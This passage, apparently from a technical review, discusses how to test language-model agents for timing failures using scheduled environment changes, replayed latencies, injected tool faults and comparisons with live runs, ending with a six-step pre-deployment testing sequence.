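A turn-based test can catch timing failures by changing the environment on a schedule. A static page doesn't change by itself, so somebody has to write the change. The harness gives the agent an observation, alters a price or moves a button while the agent decides, and then carries out the agent's action. DYNWEB tests agents in much the same way on invented pages, although the clock on those pages keeps running.

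Such a test needs two controls. In one, nothing changes, which shows whether the agent can do the task at all. In the other, something irrelevant changes, which shows whether the agent cancels actions needlessly.

The schedule can reveal only errors that its designer thought of. A designer who schedules only price changes won't discover that a cookie banner that loads late covers the "buy" button.

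The delays that Gaia2 measures vary from run to run. A tester can make them repeatable by recording latencies once, on the servers the agent will run on and at the hours people will use it, and replaying them in each test.

Drawing a recorded latency at random for each decision would be a mistake, because it breaks the link between hard decisions and long answers. In Barazandeh and colleagues' simulated laboratory, ignoring that link made the predicted gain about three times the actual one. The tester can keep the link by calculating each latency from the length of the answer the agent has just given. Only the generation speed and the other delays then come from the records, as a pair measured at the same moment. Suppose the records show 50 tokens per second and one second of other delay on a quiet morning, but 20 tokens per second and four seconds on a busy afternoon. A 300-token answer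 then takes 7 seconds in the morning and 19 in the afternoon, so a login code that expires after 15 seconds would work only in the morning.

Records from an ordinary week may not cover the worst case. During a sale, for example, servers may slow down just as prices and stock change fastest.

If testers score an agent on the same tasks both with the environment paused while it thinks and in real time, they can tell whether it can't do the tasks or does them too slowly. Testers rarely publish both scores. Pan and colleagues compared their benchmark with 14 others and found that three had a partial paused control and none had a complete one. A report should also give the median and slowest latencies, the default action and the number of late answers, so that readers can interpret the two scores.

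### Injected delays and faults

Some researchers add delays and faults to agent benchmarks. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues placed a program between agents and their tools. The program can corrupt a tool's answer, replace it with an error, delay it by 30 seconds or never return it. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects. Across 25 tasks, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of two related models was no more robust to the faults than the smaller one.

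This is strong evidence that faulty tools make agents perform worse, but weak evidence about timing. Delays and missing answers made up 9.7% of the mix, and delays alone about 1.5%. Each task could also run for 3,000 seconds, so a 30-second delay would rarely cause a failure by itself. The mix reflects the bugs people report, and they may not report an occasional slow answer.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected timeouts, rate limits and incomplete data into tasks such as booking travel, and one type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. When the harness injects a timeout, it replaces the tool's answer with an error message but doesn't move the environment forward. The test can therefore show whether the agent tries again, but not whether the second attempt would come too late. An injected delay tests timing only if the environment moves forward while the agent waits.

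Coping with faults and meeting deadlines are also separate abilities. Gaia2's Noise tasks add random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam. GPT-5 at high effort scored highest on them, at 35.4%, but failed every Time task.

### Does an adapted score predict live performance?

None of these studies tests whether an adapted turn-based score predicts how well the same language-model agent meets time limits in live use. In a small check by Jiang and colleagues, agents that withstood layout changes on invented pages also withstood them on two real sites, and those that failed on the invented pages failed on the real ones too. But those results depend mostly on how an agent clicks, so they don't show that the method can predict failure rates.

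In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator and in a real home, where a camera watched the lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. In the real home, the camera showed that in 42 of them the light had not yet reached the right state when it was checked, less than a second after the command. There were no failures once the lights had settled. The delay came from the lamp, not the agent, so an agent that checks its work sooner is more likely to make this error.

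They then used measured trials to forecast which tests that passed in software would fail on real devices. For a new case, a door sensor that switches on a lamp, the forecast beat a cruder one in all 11 sessions. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled daylight, a simple table of measured delays did better than the forecast. A second simulator agreed with the first whenever both produced a result, so in those cases it caught no failures that the first had missed. The forecasts cover only one home and one arrangement of devices, and the commands came from fixed plans, not a language model.

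Robotics has more evidence on how well tests predict real performance, but it concerns realism in general. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the error in a robot model's predicted actions on recorded data correlated only weakly with real success (0.308). For a simulation that closely matched the real scene, the correlation was 0.924. *Static and Plugged* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.66 between a static test and trials on a real robot. Neither comparison varied the delay, so even the 0.924 correlation doesn't show that a simulation gets timing right.

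A few live runs can make a large simulated test more useful if the two sets of results agree. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few real trials of the same tasks. When the simulated results predicted the real ones poorly, the extra simulated trials added no precision.

If a live score is lower than the adapted score, the cause may be a difference in users rather than timing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment with text-based customer-service tasks in which agents scored higher with simulated users than with real ones on moderately difficult tasks, and lower on hard ones. To test the adaptations properly, researchers would have to score many agents on adapted and live versions of the same tasks, with the same users. They could then check whether the adapted score predicts the live score better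 than the paused score and latency do.

### A testing sequence before deployment

Until somebody does that, a team about to deploy an agent has to check the prediction for itself:

1. List the actions that could do the most harm, such as paying or deleting, and what each one relies on.
2. Run the agent on live observations without letting it act. Record how long it takes, including at busy hours, and how often the things it relies on change. Then apply the criterion.
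3. Run the full set of tasks on a paused clock. Keep at least one fast model as a candidate even if it scores lower here, because the order may reverse on a running clock.
4. For actions that don't meet the criterion, add scheduled changes and replayed latencies. Fix what fails, for example by checking the price again before the click.
5. Run a sample of the same tasks on a running clock and compare the results with those from steps 3 and 4. If they disagree, find out why before relying on the adapted test.
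6. Release the agent in stages and keep time-stamped records. Repeat steps 2 and 5 whenever the model, provider or harness changes.

The sample in step 5 can be small if the effect of timing is large. Suppose a team runs 50 tasks once on each clock, and the agent passes eight of them only when the clock is paused and one only when it is running. The other 41 tasks give the same result both ways and don't help to tell the clocks apart. If the clock made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would have a probability of

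$$\frac{2\,(1 + 9)}{2^9} \approx 4\%$$

Rare failures take many more runs to detect. An agent that completes all 50 tasks on the running clock could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. The team should therefore focus most of its running-clock tests on the harmful actions from step 1.
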